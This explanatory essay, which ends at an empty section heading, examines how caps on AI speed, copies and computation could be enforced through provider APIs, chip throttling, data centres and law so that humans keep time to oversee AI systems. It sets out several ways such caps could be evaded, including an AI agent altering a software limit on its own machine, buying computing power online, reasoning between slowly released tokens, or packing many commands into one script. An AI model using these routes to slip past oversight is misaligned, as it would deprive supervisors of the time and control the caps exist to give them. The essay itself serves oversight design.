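# Enforcing limits on AI speed and throughput through APIs, chips and data centres

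## What a throughput cap limits, and where it can be applied

A throughput cap is an enforced upper limit on how fast an AI system runs, or on how much it computes in a given time. A cap might limit a single running copy of a model to a few words a second, all the copies a company runs to a set daily output, or a data centre to a set rate of computation.

People want such caps mainly for oversight. Supervisors need time to notice a problem with an AI system, diagnose it and respond, which can take hours or days even when everyone hurries. A system that works a hundred times faster than its supervisors gets through a year of work in under four days, so it could finish acting on a mistake or a hostile plan before anybody has read the logs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) argues that a slowed system needs much longer to deliver output of the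 same quality, which "buys time for investigation".

The idea of capping an AI's speed predates today's chatbots. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting an AI's computing power and memory to roughly human levels. They wanted to prevent what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. They acknowledged that hardware limits would not be enough, because a system no faster than a person could still think far better than one. The same is true of every cap described below, which can give people more time but can't ensure that they use it well.

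### How a language model runs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has fixed. Running the trained model, called inference, means doing arithmetic with those numbers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

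Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once because they are already available. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. At each step, it must fetch the model's weights from memory again.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches, while decode for a few users does so little that the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. In Ma and Forzani's simulation of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, cutting the main memory's clock rate to an eighth of normal reduced decode speed by 68%. Users notice prefill as the pause before an answer begins. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that this pause lengthened with the prompt in all four models tested, by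 a nearly constant amount per added token for the Claude models and by a growing amount for the GPT-5.6 models.

Because a chip sits mostly idle during decode, operators batch many users' conversations together on the same hardware. The chip then fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token of every conversation in the batch. Batching raises total output a great deal but slows each user's stream somewhat. Operators choose how large to make the batches, which is one reason the same model can run at very different speeds.

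### Two rules of thumb

Engineers use two rules to estimate the computing resources that inference needs. The first is that a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes noticeable in long texts.

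The second rule concerns a single stream:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Bandwidth here means the total number of bytes per second that the chips sharing the work on one token can fetch from memory.

For example, the current flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. By the first rule, each token takes about 98 billion FLOP, or roughly 10^11. Suppose an operator stores each parameter in one byte and runs the model on a server whose chips together fetch 32 trillion bytes and perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP every second (round figures, chosen for the example). By the second rule, one stream can reach at most 32 trillion ÷ 49 billion, or about 650 tokens per second, which uses less than 1% of the server's arithmetic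 capacity.

The same server can read a prompt (prefill) much faster than it can write. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, requires about 10^16 FLOP, which the server could in principle process in a little over a second. Writing 100,000 tokens would take two and a half minutes at the theoretical maximum, or 21 minutes at the 78.1 tokens per second that the article lists for DeepSeek's model. A limit on how fast a model writes therefore does not limit how fast it reads.

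Actual speeds are well below the ceiling, partly because chips lose time exchanging data and partly because of batching. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens go through different sub-networks. A large enough batch uses all the sub-networks, so each step fetches all 1.6 trillion bytes rather than 49 billion. Our imaginary server could do that only 20 times a second, so each user would get at most 20 tokens per second, though it could serve a very large number of users at once.

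Speculative decoding can also exceed this ceiling. A small helper module predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. When three predictions are right, the chip has fetched the weights once and produced at least three tokens. DeepSeek offers such a module with its model. The second rule therefore limits how many times per second the chips can go through the weights, which is the same as limiting tokens per second only when each pass yields one token.

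### Speed, copies and computation per token

Three quantities determine the rate at which an AI system works: serial speed, which is how fast one running copy produces output, in tokens per second; the number of copies running in parallel; and the computation used for each token. Their product is the total computation rate in FLOP/s. Throughput is the total output or computation of all the copies in a given time.

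Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each, using 10^11 FLOP per token, for a total of 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If a rule limits serial speed to 5 tokens per second, the company can reach the same total by running 1,000 copies. If the rule instead allows only 10 copies, the company can move them to faster hardware and run each at 500 tokens per second. If the rule limits computation to 10^10 FLOP per token, which in practice means smaller models, the company can run 1,000 copies at the original speed. Under any of these rules, the company could also exceed its original total.

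A cap on just one of the three quantities (serial speed, number of copies or computation per token) can still be useful, because they are poor substitutes for each other in some kinds of work. A thousand slow copies can search a million documents as well as a hundred fast ones, but they cannot speed up a proof or a negotiation in which every step waits for the one before. Serial speed therefore matters to someone worried about an AI system outpacing people in a live crisis, while the number of copies matters more to someone worried about the total amount of work AI systems do. Bostrom's other two categories, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote them, match the other two quantities fairly well. Collective superintelligence, a large number of lesser minds working together, corresponds to the number of copies. Quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter, corresponds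 to computation per token, though this is only a loose proxy because better training can make a model smarter without adding computation per token.

A cap in FLOP/s limits the product of the three and lets the operator choose the mix. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed numerical caps in this unit. An operator can shift the mix by changing the model. Ma and Forzani point out that an operator whose chips have slowed down can keep up the old pace by switching to a weaker model. They count this as a success too, because the weaker model is less dangerous.

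A cap on total throughput can also be too loose to slow any single stream. Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered limiting an AI to the number of operations per second that a human brain performs, and cited Bostrom's estimate of at most 10^17. One stream of DeepSeek's model at 78.1 tokens per second needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^17 would let about 13,000 such streams run at once, each many times faster than a person reads. Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought a limit on operations was insufficient for a different reason. The brain may not use its operations efficiently, so a machine might do more with fewer.

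Commercial services already treat speed and volume separately. OpenAI sells a faster tier of its models, and its developer page *Fast mode* explains that a model's fast and standard tiers share one rate limit, which caps how much a customer can use in a given period. A customer who pays for the fast tier gets answers sooner, but the limit stays the same.

### Human and machine speeds

The best figures for human reading speed come from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, well below the 300 that textbooks long gave as the norm. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Reading aloud averages 183 words per minute. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180, and Brysbaert notes that other estimates of speech rate are similar. At three quarters of a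 word per token, silent reading works out at 5.3 tokens per second and speech at 3 to 4.

Large models write about ten times as fast as that in ordinary service. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives output speeds of 54 tokens per second for Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 52 for Anthropic's Opus 5. The company's *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives 104 for Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表 40％低コストになり、OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」を一部で上回る*, Opus 5.5, announced in September 2026, produces output more than 30% faster than Opus 5. That would put it near 70 tokens per second.

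OpenAI and Anthropic both sell fast modes that run at up to 2.5 times the standard rate. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes its version as the same model, with no change in quality, configured to favour speed over cost efficiency. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run at up to 750 tokens per second for a small group of customers, up to 14 times the standard speed. It runs on hardware from Cerebras, which builds wafer-sized chips with the memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Given the second rule of thumb, one would expect this design to produce a fast single stream. OpenAI has since extended the Ultrafast tier to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

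| | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Multiple of silent reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook narration | 140–180 | 3.1–4.0 | 0.6–0.8 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 1 | Brysbaert |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 2,340 | 52 | 10 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 2,430 | 54 | 10 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, standard | 4,680 | 104 | 20 | Artificial Analysis |
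| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | up to 5,850 | up to 130 | up to 25 | 2.5 times the standard speed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 33,750 | up to 750 | up to 142 | OpenAI |

Nobody has a good figure for human thought in tokens per second, but reading speed measures how fast people can take in text, which is what matters for oversight. A person takes about ten hours to read what one copy of GPT-6 Astra writes in an hour. At the full Ultrafast speed, an hour of output takes 142 hours to read, or nearly 18 working days, and a full day of output would take more than a year and a half of working days. The old worry that AI could do years of thinking in days is therefore roughly right for a single stream at the fastest speed now on sale, if a token written counts the same as a token read. It was not right at the standard speeds, where a day of output takes about a month to read at eight hours a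 day.

A cap at human pace would have to slow today's models by one or two orders of magnitude, because they produce output somewhere between 10 and 140 times as fast as people do. Comparing raw hardware suggests a gap of seven orders of magnitude, since Bostrom observed that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second. The hardware comparison overstates the gap in output because, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution, the brain does far more in parallel.

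### Where a cap can sit

There are four places to apply a limit, and different people control each of them.

The first is the provider's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The company that serves the model controls the API, and it may not be the company that trained the model. The second is the chip. Its designer decides what limits go into the circuits and built-in software, although a government or another holder of cryptographic keys might decide when those limits apply. The third is the data centre. Its operator, often a cloud company, controls how many chips run and what they run, and outside inspectors could check the operator's claims there. The fourth is the law, which legislatures write and regulators enforce.

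Unlike the other options, law can slow a system only indirectly, by requiring a provider, a chip maker or an operator to do so. Governments have hardly imposed such requirements so far. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main computation thresholds that governments have set, including the European Union's 10^25 FLOP. All of them apply to the computation used to train a model, and none attaches a duty to running it.

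The choice among the other three depends largely on whom one distrusts. A provider can immediately slow down its customers with software it already has, but that does not help if the provider itself is distrusted. A software limit may also fail against the AI. Ma and Forzani worry that agents with broad access to the computer they run on could alter a software limit on the same machine, so they want the limit built into circuits that no software can change. Even then, the limit applies only to chips that have it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy pointed out in 2018 that limited hardware does not really restrict an AI that can buy computing power online. People can also avoid a provider's limit by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, and running it on their own machines.

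## Choosing the quantity to cap and the number

A workable rule must first name the quantity it caps, then state whose use of it is counted together and set a number, because nobody could check a rule that only told companies to run their AI more slowly.

### Four quantities

A limit on tokens per second per copy restrains serial speed, which gives a person a chance to follow what one running copy is doing and perhaps interrupt it. The provider can measure the speed from timestamps in its own logs, and customers can check it roughly with a stopwatch. But customers can only time when the text arrives, so a server that finished a long plan in one second and released it over ten minutes would pass their check.

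An operator can respect this limit and still get a great deal done by running more copies or a larger model, or by having an agent write a one-line command that starts hours of work by other software. Some reasoning may also never become tokens. Researchers have built models that pass their internal state, a long list of numbers, back through the network several times before writing the next word. Such a model could write slowly and still do a lot of thinking between words. Many commercial models also hide their reasoning from users, but they write it as tokens, which a rule can count like any others.

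A limit on total tokens per day or month restrains volume but barely affects speed. It is the easiest of the four to measure, because providers already count tokens for billing. A customer allowed a million tokens a day would take five and a half hours to use them at 50 tokens per second, but only 22 minutes at 750 tokens per second, so the cap would not constrain the faster use in a crisis that unfolds in twenty minutes. The operator can also get more from the allowance by using more computation per token, or by adopting a newer model that solves the same problem in fewer tokens.

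A limit on FLOP/s per system covers speed, number of copies and computation per token together. It also covers reasoning that never becomes text, because that reasoning still takes arithmetic. An inspector can calculate an upper bound without inspecting software, by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. The rule has to state a numerical precision, because chips perform several times as many operations per second at low precision as at high precision. Deciding what counts as one system is harder. Two clusters that exchange messages once an hour might be one system or two, and an operator who can count them as two gets twice the allowance. A more efficient model also does more work within the same limit, and counting operations would not reveal the increase.

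An inference budget limits the total computation that goes into one task. This matters because many models give better answers when they reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Measuring that total means adding up the computation of every copy and helper model that contributed. The budget does not limit speed. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a budget of 10^18 FLOP allows five million tokens. One copy writing 50 tokens per second would take 28 hours to produce them, and a thousand copies would take 100 seconds.

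An operator can get more work out of an inference budget by splitting large tasks into small ones or reusing results from earlier tasks. It can also use more compute in training so that the model needs less when it runs. Because of this trade-off, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include inference as well as training.

Some proposals apply to whole companies or countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about slowing AI development, mention a rule that would require companies to use 80% of their computation to serve customers and 20% for research and development. This would slow the development of new AI without slowing existing systems, but companies could evade it by recording research projects as sales. In the scenario quoted in *plan a by ai 2040*, a group of countries limits growth in total production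 of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year, and the United States has a limit in 2032 equivalent to 5 billion H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. Such a national limit does not specify how much of the total one AI system may use.

### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two hard limits on computation, which Aguirre believes would "prevent AI both from being too powerful and operating too quickly". He wants to stop companies from building superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

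*Keep the Future Human* proposes that countries hosting AI systems limit the total computation behind any output to 10^27 FLOP and the rate of computation to 10^20 FLOP/s. Authorities could adjust these starting values. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system. Under the tiered rules in the *Appendixes*, nobody could train or deploy a model that exceeded either limit until countries agreed to lift the cap.

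Lower thresholds would trigger other duties. Operators would report the computation used by models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first through quarterly estimates and later through cryptographic records. Developers could avoid the strictest form of liability by staying below a threshold set at least ten times lower than the caps, at no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. At each level the total is 10^7 times the rate per second, so a system running at the capped rate would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the capped total.

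A 2024 version of the essay gave much lower example limits of 10^26 FLOP in total and 10^16 FLOP/s. Aguirre calculated that this rate was about thirty times the speed of a top-end consumer graphics card. In the 2025 version, the total limit was ten times higher and the rate limit was ten thousand times higher.

#### The accounting rules

The appendix on accounting starts from an output's "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. The graph includes the model's inference, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI system produced part of the input, that system's computations count too. The same rule applies to that system's own input, and so on back to input that a human has significantly changed. Anyone who leaves out an earlier computation needs a clear reason to think it had no influence.

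Output Compute is the total computation in this graph, and its limit is 10^27 FLOP. Training and use therefore both count toward this limit. A model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have 10^26 FLOP left for any one chain of work, enough for 5 × 10^14 tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each.

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it a little further) must count the original training as well as their own. A developer who distils a model, training a small one on a large one's output, must count the training of both. Under the one exemption, if a developer trains a hundred models and a person picks the best, the training of the other ninety-nine does not count.

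For the rate cap, Keep the Future Human defines the Inference Compute Rate:

rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between outputs

For a single network running steadily, the appendix approximates this rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. In a commercial service, the approximation can differ widely from the definition. Suppose a cluster serves 10,000 customers at once, generating 50 tokens per second for each and using 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. One customer's conversation does not influence another's, so under the causal definition each conversation has a separate rate of 10^13 FLOP/s. The approximation gives the speed of the whole cluster, which is at least 10^17 FLOP/s. The two agree when everything on the cluster contributes to the same series of outputs, for example when thousands of copies read one another's work. A regulator would have to decide whether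 to count unrelated conversations in one building together.

The regulator would also have to decide how much text counts as one output. Counting each token as an output would reveal short bursts of fast work, whereas counting only whole reports that each take an hour to produce would average those bursts over the hour.

### What 10^20 FLOP/s allows

Take a model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. By the rule of thumb it has 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek's flagship. At the capped rate:

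10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second

At a speaking pace of 3.3 tokens per second, that is enough for roughly 150 million simultaneous streams. Together they would produce 4.3 × 10^13 tokens a day, which would take about 280 million people eight hours each to read.

This output would take 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each, if the chips ran at their full rated speed. Aguirre's conversions are consistent with this. He equates his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth some $5 million. The cap is a hundred times higher, so it corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or about 10,000 B200s worth some $500 million. Chips usually run far below their rated speed when generating text, so a real cluster of this size would produce fewer tokens.

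At 750 tokens per second, the fastest speed that OpenAI advertises, one copy of such a model would use 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a six-hundred-thousandth of the cap. The cap therefore limits how large a system can grow, but does not by itself limit any copy to human speed.

Aguirre's claim that his cap would stop AI from operating too quickly makes more sense for a system that uses an enormous amount of computation for each decision. If a group of copies spent 10^20 FLOP on every decision, the equivalent of 500 million tokens of reasoning, the cap would limit it to one decision a second. But Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is many AGIs, each more capable than the best human experts, running at 100 times human speed. His cap would allow 1.5 million copies of our example model to run at 100 times speaking pace. Whether they would amount to superintelligence depends on how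 capable a model of that size can become, which the rate cap does not control. He acknowledges that a limit on computation is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

The cap also does not limit the number of systems. The American limit in the 2032 scenario, 5 billion H100-equivalents, would be enough to run 50,000 systems at 10^20 FLOP/s each.

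### What a cap at human pace would have to specify

Suppose a regulator wanted to limit each copy to human reading speed, 5.3 tokens per second. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, each copy would use about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's cap. One chip of 10^15 FLOP/s has a thousand times that capacity, so counting chips can't enforce a human-pace cap, although it may be good enough for a cap on system size.

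A limit of 10^12 FLOP/s would not be enough on its own, because an operator could switch to a model that needs a tenth of the computation per token and run it at 53 tokens per second. A limit on tokens alone would also fail, because the model could do more reasoning between tokens. The rule needs both limits, along with several other terms. The values here are only examples.

| Term | Example | What an operator could do without it |
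|---|---|---|
| Writing speed | 240 words per minute, averaged over ten seconds | Write a whole day's allowance in ten minutes at 750 tokens per second |
| Text that counts | Everything the model writes, including hidden reasoning, commands and messages to other copies | Show users slow text while the model reasons at full speed |
| Computation per token | 2 × 10^11 FLOP | Move the reasoning into the gaps between tokens |
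| Copies working together | 10 | Divide the job among thousands of slow copies |
| Reading speed | A separate limit, or an explicit exemption | Feed in documents far faster than a person could read them |

The example gives the speed in words because developers choose how to divide text into tokens. With longer tokens, a model could write more words per second at the same number of tokens per second.

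The number of copies could depend on how many people are available to read the output. A copy that writes at 5.3 tokens per second around the clock produces about 458,000 tokens a day, three times what one person can read in eight hours. Ten copies would need thirty full-time readers to read everything, or fewer to read a sample.

Reading makes the limit hard to set. A model uses about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so under a strict limit of 10^12 FLOP/s it would take more than five hours to read a document of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a person would take. Few customers would pay for that. Exempting reading from the limit would keep the model useful, but the model would then have far more information about a situation than its supervisors had time to learn.

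In a note to the 2024 version of his essay, Aguirre suggested requiring a minimum time between successive computations in an AI system, once the computation leading up to the next step passes a threshold. This fits human pace better than the FLOP/s cap does, because it limits serial speed however fast the hardware is. At 5.3 tokens per second, the interval would be 0.19 seconds. If each pass through the network counts as a computation, the rule also slows down reasoning that never becomes text. An operator could still use speculative decoding to get several tokens from one pass, or run more copies of the system.

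### Why Aguirre wants hard limits

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. Managing powerful but acceptable systems will involve many grey areas and require strong institutions. He wants prohibitions to have definitions that are "as crisp as possible" and to be practical to verify and enforce. His plan depends on an agreement between at least the United States and China, and neither would comply without some assurance that the other was complying too.

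He thinks computation suits this purpose because, given good rules, people can count and audit it with little ambiguity. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but advanced chips are scarce, expensive and dependent on very few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority. Inspectors could check how much computation took place without seeing anyone's data or models. A simple limit might also be quicker to adopt than detailed regulation such as the European Union's AI Act, which took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

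Aguirre concedes that his numbers would become outdated. As chips get faster, a fixed limit would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single chips. As algorithms improve, governments may need to lower the limit, or computation may matter much less and they may need rules based on risk or capability instead. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year, and the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

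If the most capable AI systems improved at that second rate, regulators would have to cut the limits about a hundredfold in five years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The rate cap would fall from 10^20 to 10^18 FLOP/s, Aguirre's current reporting threshold. He estimated in 2025 that hardware of that speed cost about $5 million. After five years of 30% reductions, it would cost about $840,000, and inspectors would be looking for clusters that a small company could afford.

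His plan gives an international agency the power to lower the limit in response to better algorithms, or to raise it if that proves safe. This makes the limit less simple, because to set a new number the agency would have to judge how capable AI systems had become, and the countries involved might well disagree about that.

### Computation as a proxy for capability

The main criticism of limits on computation is that they measure the wrong thing. Aguirre himself describes computation as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and either proxy can fail. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". According to Ansari, she also holds that more training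 computation does not consistently mean more risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold on training computation. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or let a model do more computation when it runs. As an illustration of the last method, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

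These criticisms are about training thresholds, and Aguirre's accounting addresses a good part of them. It counts all of the original model's computation towards a fine-tuned model and the teacher's computation towards a distilled model, and it counts repeated attempts towards both the total and the rate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report of roughly four units of inference computation for every unit of training computation, so a rule that counted only training would miss about four-fifths of the computation.

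No accounting method can fix the problem of algorithmic progress, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that training thresholds may need very frequent updates because of it. The report also says that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computation, and that training computation is a weak guide to risk because it leaves out how widely people distribute and use a model. It advises against relying on training computation alone. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which examines the dangers of models that need little computation, likewise calls computation alone "an increasingly limited proxy for AI risk".

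Defenders reply that the alternatives also have serious problems. The obvious alternative is to test models and regulate the dangerous ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unanticipated failures. It defends computation as an indirect but objective measure that lets governments step in early, and would let regulators revise thresholds quickly, with a broad set of capability tests to help them choose the new numbers. The California report also cites as an advantage that developers can estimate training computation before the model exists. *Small models, big threats* favours capability tests as a complement to limits on computation, but acknowledges that good tests take a lot of expertise and that benchmarks soon go out of date.

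How much the objection matters depends on what the cap is for. A cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities from existing relies completely on the link between computation and capability, which better algorithms steadily weaken. A cap meant to give supervisors time relies on that link much less, because fifty tokens per second are equally hard to keep up with whether a large model or a small one wrote them. Better models are still a problem for this second kind of cap. They accomplish more with the same amount of text, so a supervisor could read every word and still have less and less time to respond to what the system was doing.

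## Capping speed and volume at the API

Companies that sell access to AI models already limit how much each customer can use them. These limits mostly control volume and do little to slow a model down, and they don't apply to the provider's own use of its models.

### How providers limit customers today

A provider counts each customer's requests and tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits for each model on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists limits on requests and tokens per minute, without separating input tokens from output tokens. A customer who reaches any one limit has to wait, even if they are well below the others.

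The limits depend on the customer's usage tier, and customers move up automatically as they spend more or build up a history. At OpenAI, a customer reaches the lowest paid tier after buying $5 of credit and the highest after buying $500. Each tier also has a monthly spending limit. These are the published limits for the two companies' flagship-class models:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending limit |
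|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 input, 400,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic Build, Claude Opus 5.5 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 input, 1,000,000 output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale, Claude Opus 5.5 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 input, 2,000,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Build, GPT-6 Astra | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch, GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | $5,000 |
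| OpenAI Grow, GPT-6 Astra | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

Even the Start tier allows far more output than anyone could supervise by reading. Its limit of 400,000 output tokens per minute is about 6,700 per second, enough for nearly 130 copies of a model each writing 52 tokens per second. About 1,260 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

Providers can also change their limits whenever they choose. On the Start tier, Anthropic allows 1,000 requests per minute for Opus 5 but 4,000 for the newer Opus 5.5, although the token limits are the same. New customers may begin in an evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as they build up a history. A regulator who relied on a provider's own limits for safety would have no assurance that they would stay the same.

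Over a month, spending limits restrict use much more than rate limits do. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Vercel, which resells access to many models, lists the model's output at $50 per million tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, a customer with a $500 monthly limit could buy 10 million output tokens. At a million tokens per minute, the customer would use them up in ten minutes, though one person would need about 65 working days to read them. A customer at OpenAI's top tier could buy 4 billion output tokens within the monthly limit and use them up in 100 minutes.

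When a customer exceeds a limit, the provider returns the standard web error 429. If the limit is temporary, the error usually includes the number of seconds to wait, and the customer's software can then retry automatically. Anthropic returns the same error when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap, but retries fail until the next month begins or the customer gets a higher limit. OpenAI also lets customers set their own spending alerts, which send a message while traffic continues, and hard limits, which block further requests.

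Providers count tokens in different ways, so the same limit can permit very different amounts of work. Google's tokens-per-minute limit for its Gemini models counts only input tokens. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a limit on Amazon's cloud service that counts each output token as ten, so a quota of a million tokens allows at most 100,000 output tokens.

Anthropic usually doesn't count input stored from an earlier request towards its limits on input tokens per minute. If 80% of a customer's input is stored, a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute lets the model take in 10 million. This exemption makes sense for limiting computation, because reusing stored input avoids most of the arithmetic, but less sense for keeping a model from taking in information much faster than its supervisors can.

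### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with a standard method called the token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits to use the service, not units of text, so I will call them credits.

Each customer has a counter that holds at most B credits and gains r credits per second until it is full. Under a limit on output, each token the model writes uses up one credit. When the counter reaches zero, the provider refuses further work until credits return. Over a period of t seconds:

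maximum use = B + rt

The formula holds because a customer starts with at most B credits, gains at most rt more, and can't spend credits that aren't there.

A limit of 600 output tokens per minute could be set with r = 10 credits per second and B = 600. The long-run average then can't go much above 10 tokens per second. In an hour the customer could get at most 600 + 36,000 = 36,600 tokens, or 10.2 per second. But a full counter lets the first 600 tokens through as fast as the server can write them, which takes 0.8 seconds at the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI advertises for its Ultrafast mode. The customer could get 1,200 tokens in the first minute, twice the nominal limit, by using the full counter and the 600 credits added during that minute.

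A smaller counter reduces the burst. With B = 10 and the same refill rate, the customer could get at most 20 tokens in any second. Similarly, Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second. That spreads out the requests, but each one can still produce a long answer at full speed.

Some limits apply to how fast a customer's use grows. Once a customer sends a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises raising the rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from a million to the top tier's 40 million would take over two hours. OpenAI does this to protect its servers from sudden load, but supervisors could use the same kind of limit to get some warning before an AI system greatly expands its work.

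### What a true speed limit would add

A provider enforces a rate limit by refusing work after a customer has used too much, but a speed limit has to let the work continue slowly. If a provider enforced a limit of 10 tokens per second with refusals alone, the model would write a few words quickly and then stop mid-sentence. The provider would instead have to pace the output, so that 600 tokens took a minute.

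Providers can already slow customers down without refusing their requests. When a customer's traffic in OpenAI's fast mode grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some of the requests at standard speed and charge the standard price. A regulator could require a similar switch to a much lower speed, though every provider's standard service is still far faster than a human.

A provider can pace output by generating text slowly, or by generating it quickly and releasing it slowly. If the model is sending commands to software on the customer's computer, both methods delay the commands equally, because the software can't run a command before it arrives. But some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's own servers. If the provider only slows the release, a model could search, read the results and search again many times before the customer received any text. For these tools, the provider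 has to slow generation or delay each use of a tool.

Slow generation occupies memory for longer, because the server has to keep its intermediate results for a conversation until the answer is finished. Generating an answer at 10 tokens per second takes five times as long as at 50. The provider can partly offset this by serving more conversations in each batch, but only until memory runs out.

Limiting how fast a model writes would not slow an agent much if its commands were short. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it writes a command, software runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. At 10 tokens per second, a 20-token command takes two seconds to write, so an agent could issue up to 1,800 of them in an hour. If the provider also required a minute between steps, the agent could issue at most 60 an hour, and a person might have time to check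 each one. However, a job of 500 steps would then take more than eight hours. The provider could shorten such jobs by delaying only steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

To enforce such a delay, the provider has to know which requests come from the same agent, but it usually knows only which account sent them. Two of the three providers whose documentation Ansari examined most closely have features that authenticate the sequence of an agent's tool calls, which could help link one step to the next. Linking requests to an agent is easier when the provider hosts the agent as well as the model, as Anthropic does with its Managed Agents service. Even then, an agent could put a hundred commands into one script and run them in a single step, so the delay would also have to apply to what the script does.

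### Inference budgets

The simplest inference budget is a maximum output length for each response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum of 128,000 tokens for the model of that name. At the standard speed of 54 tokens per second, the model would take 40 minutes to write a response of that length, and a person would need nearly seven hours to read it. Customers can set a lower maximum. But an agent may make thousands of requests during one task, so a limit on each response does not limit the task's total output.

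Providers also let customers adjust how much a model reasons before it answers. Astra has five settings, from low to max. They influence how many tokens the model uses but don't set a hard limit.

A budget could include hidden reasoning by using data that providers already collect for billing. According to Ansari, all four providers in the study report reasoning tokens in their usage records, separately from the text that users see. Anthropic applies its output limit to the tokens the model generates, and its usage records list reasoning as part of the output. The public can't easily check these counts, however, because customers don't see all the text being counted.

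#### How well models keep to a budget

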